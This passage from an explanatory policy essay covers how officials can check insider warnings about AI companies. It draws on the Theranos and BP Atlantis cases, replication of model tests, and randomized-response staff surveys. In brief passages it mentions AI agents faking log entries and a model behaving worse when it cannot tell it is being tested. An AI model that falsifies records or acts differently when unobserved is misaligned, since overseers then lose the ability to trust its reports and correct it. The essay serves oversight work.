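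Theranos replied with a large package of documents, and CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) explains why the agency rejected it. On several points the company wrote "No patient impact is expected" without showing how it knew. It also cited exhibits that weren't in the package. It appeared to have judged its results for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart attacks, against an unsuitable range. Four out of five were unacceptable when CMS compared them with the results from all participating laboratories. An official who receives a similar assurance from an AI company should ask for the calculation behind it.

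Theranos eventually voided every patient test run on the device, but the inspection didn't confirm every accusation. Theranos publicly pointed out that CMS had issued no findings on several allegations in the press, including that the company had cheated on proficiency tests. The lack of findings doesn't prove those allegations false. But because one accurate claim doesn't make the others true, an official should record which parts of a warning he has confirmed.

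### A warning that did not

Kenneth Abbott worked as a contractor from August 2008 to February 2009 in the administrative offices of BP's Atlantis project, an oil and gas platform in the Gulf of Mexico. He claimed BP was running the platform without engineer-approved drawings. In June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion at another BP site, he told Congress that Atlantis could be a "ticking time bomb".

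Abbott's main evidence was a spreadsheet that listed the drawings, many of them apparently unapproved. He had spot-checked 300 to 400 documents. An engineer hired to help with his lawsuit gave a second opinion based on the same spreadsheet. Abbott also had an email in which his predecessor warned that inaccurate drawings could lead to "catastrophic Operator errors".

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which then regulated offshore drilling, assigned eight engineers to investigate. According to BOEMRE's *BP's Atlantis Oil and Gas Production Platform* (2011), they reviewed more than 3,400 drawings and related documents, interviewed 29 BP employees and contractors, and watched underwater footage of the equipment. They found that BP's database was indeed disorganized, and that BP had broken the rules by not submitting some revised drawings.

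But the people operating the platform didn't rely on that database. BP had given them separate packages of drawings before production began. The predecessor told investigators he had exaggerated because he wanted his bosses to give his team more time. BOEMRE found no evidence that the disorganized files had made the platform unsafe, or that Abbott had been in a position to judge whether they had.

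Abbott was right about an observed fact, but according to BOEMRE, he was wrong about what it meant. An AI engineer could make the same mistake if she found a monitor off and didn't know that another team was running a second one.

The investigation had weaknesses of its own. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2013) says the first phase took place at BP's offices, where BP employees reportedly walked into the investigators' workspace and asked probing questions. Structural engineers on the team argued with their managers about whether certain safety rules covered the underwater equipment, and the dispute was still unresolved at the end of 2013. The Inspector General did not substantiate a complaint that the investigation was flawed. *New Concerns Over BP Atlantis Gulf Oil Rig*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, drew on the same report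 but stressed that three of the structural engineers had judged the platform likely to be unsafe.

Abbott lost his lawsuit in 2014, and a federal appeals court upheld that result (Haynes, 2017). But according to the law firm Liskow, which acted on BP's side, the appeal on his fraud claim depended on whether any violations were "material". That roughly means whether they mattered to the government's decisions, not whether the platform was safe.

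BOEMRE took almost two years to reach its answer, partly because the Deepwater Horizon disaster interrupted the work. An AI company can release and replace a model in less time, so officials would have to check the most urgent claims about AI within days.

### Checking a claim about a model

The official who heard from the evaluator should start by getting the original transcripts rather than relying on her summary. He needs all 200, including those that don't support her. Agents can fake entries, as some did in the Hugging Face breach, so he should compare the transcripts with records the model couldn't edit, such as the computing provider's.

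Next, the official finds someone who disagrees with the evaluator. He can ask her who her best-informed critic is and what that person would say, then speak to the critic without mentioning her. If the two disagree about how many transcripts contain the remark, someone can count them. If they agree on the number but not on what it means, he needs a new test and should ask each of them what result would change their mind.

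An interview is rarely enough by itself. Abbott's predecessor had an obvious reason to play down an alarming email once Congress was interested in it, so the investigators also examined the seven volumes of drawings and certificates that BP had given to the platform's operators.

The official also asks the company for its explanation and the underlying data, including abandoned runs, the number of attempts and the model version used in each. He can protect his source by asking several companies at once.

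Finally, testers at CAISI or UK AISI can repeat the test. They would remove the clues that might reveal it as a test, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model behaves worse. They need enough runs to catch rare behavior. If the model misbehaves in 2% of realistic runs, testers have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 20 runs, and they need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small test that finds no misbehavior is therefore only weak evidence against the evaluator's claim.

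Officials should run the test themselves. Theranos invited important visitors to watch its device appear to analyze their blood. Nguyen describes how the device was actually running a "null protocol" and that staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.

### Who comes forward

People who contact officials are not a random sample of staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical employees, of whom 50 are gravely worried about its models. If 20% of the worried employees and 1% of the others contact an official, the official will hear from about ten of each. About half of those who contact the official will be gravely worried, compared with 5% of the staff.

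The insiders who contact an official are a poor guide to what staff in general think. This matters most when the official is weighing forecasts and judgments of risk. A genuine log, however, is equally good evidence no matter how anxious or calm the person who sends it is.

A company's staff as a whole are a selected group too. People who think the company is reckless may refuse to join or may leave, so those who remain could be unusually relaxed about risk. A company with a reputation for safety may attract people who worry more than most researchers.

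An insider can be right even when most of her colleagues disagree with her. If only three people have read a log, for example, the colleagues who haven't read it will outnumber them. An official who hears of such a disagreement should ask how many of the insider's colleagues have seen the evidence.

In at least 90% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The share may be lower among whistleblowers in general, because people who understood only part of the situation, as BOEMRE thought Abbott did, are probably less likely to succeed and become famous.

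### Asking everyone

Homewood and colleagues suggest an anonymous survey of all technical staff to counter self-censorship. An outside body should run it, so that managers never see individual answers. It should ask about events as well as opinions, for example whether the employee has seen anyone skip a required safety test or misreport its result in the past six months.

Many employees won't answer the survey. If 400 out of 1,000 respond and 80 say they have seen such an event, that is 20% of respondents. But the share of all staff who have seen one could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the non-respondents have, to 68%, if all of them have. Inviting non-respondents a second time would help more than a more sophisticated analysis.

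Survey answers can also reveal who gave them. If they include someone's team, office and start date, the survey may not be anonymous. The organizers can ask for fewer personal details and publish results only for groups of at least 20 or so.

They can also use a technique called randomized response. Each employee secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, she answers honestly. A "yes" therefore can't prove anything about her, but officials can still estimate the true rate across the group. If 220 of 400 respondents answer "yes", about 200 of those answers come from the coin. The other 20 come from the 200 or so people who answered honestly, which suggests a true rate of about 10%. This estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, compared with three for a direct question.

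Insiders can still have reasons to give false answers when they are anonymous. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people were willing to be dishonest as a group when they shared the rewards, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could have a similar effect.

A survey also works badly for secrets that few people know. If three employees out of 1,000 report a hidden incident, officials may assume those three misread the question. Surveys are better at finding widespread problems, such as pressure to rush tests.

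Surveys could also help officials interpret silence from a company. If only 40% of its staff say they would tell the government about a serious concealed problem, a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The share who would actually report is probably even lower, because it is easier to say so in a survey than to do it.
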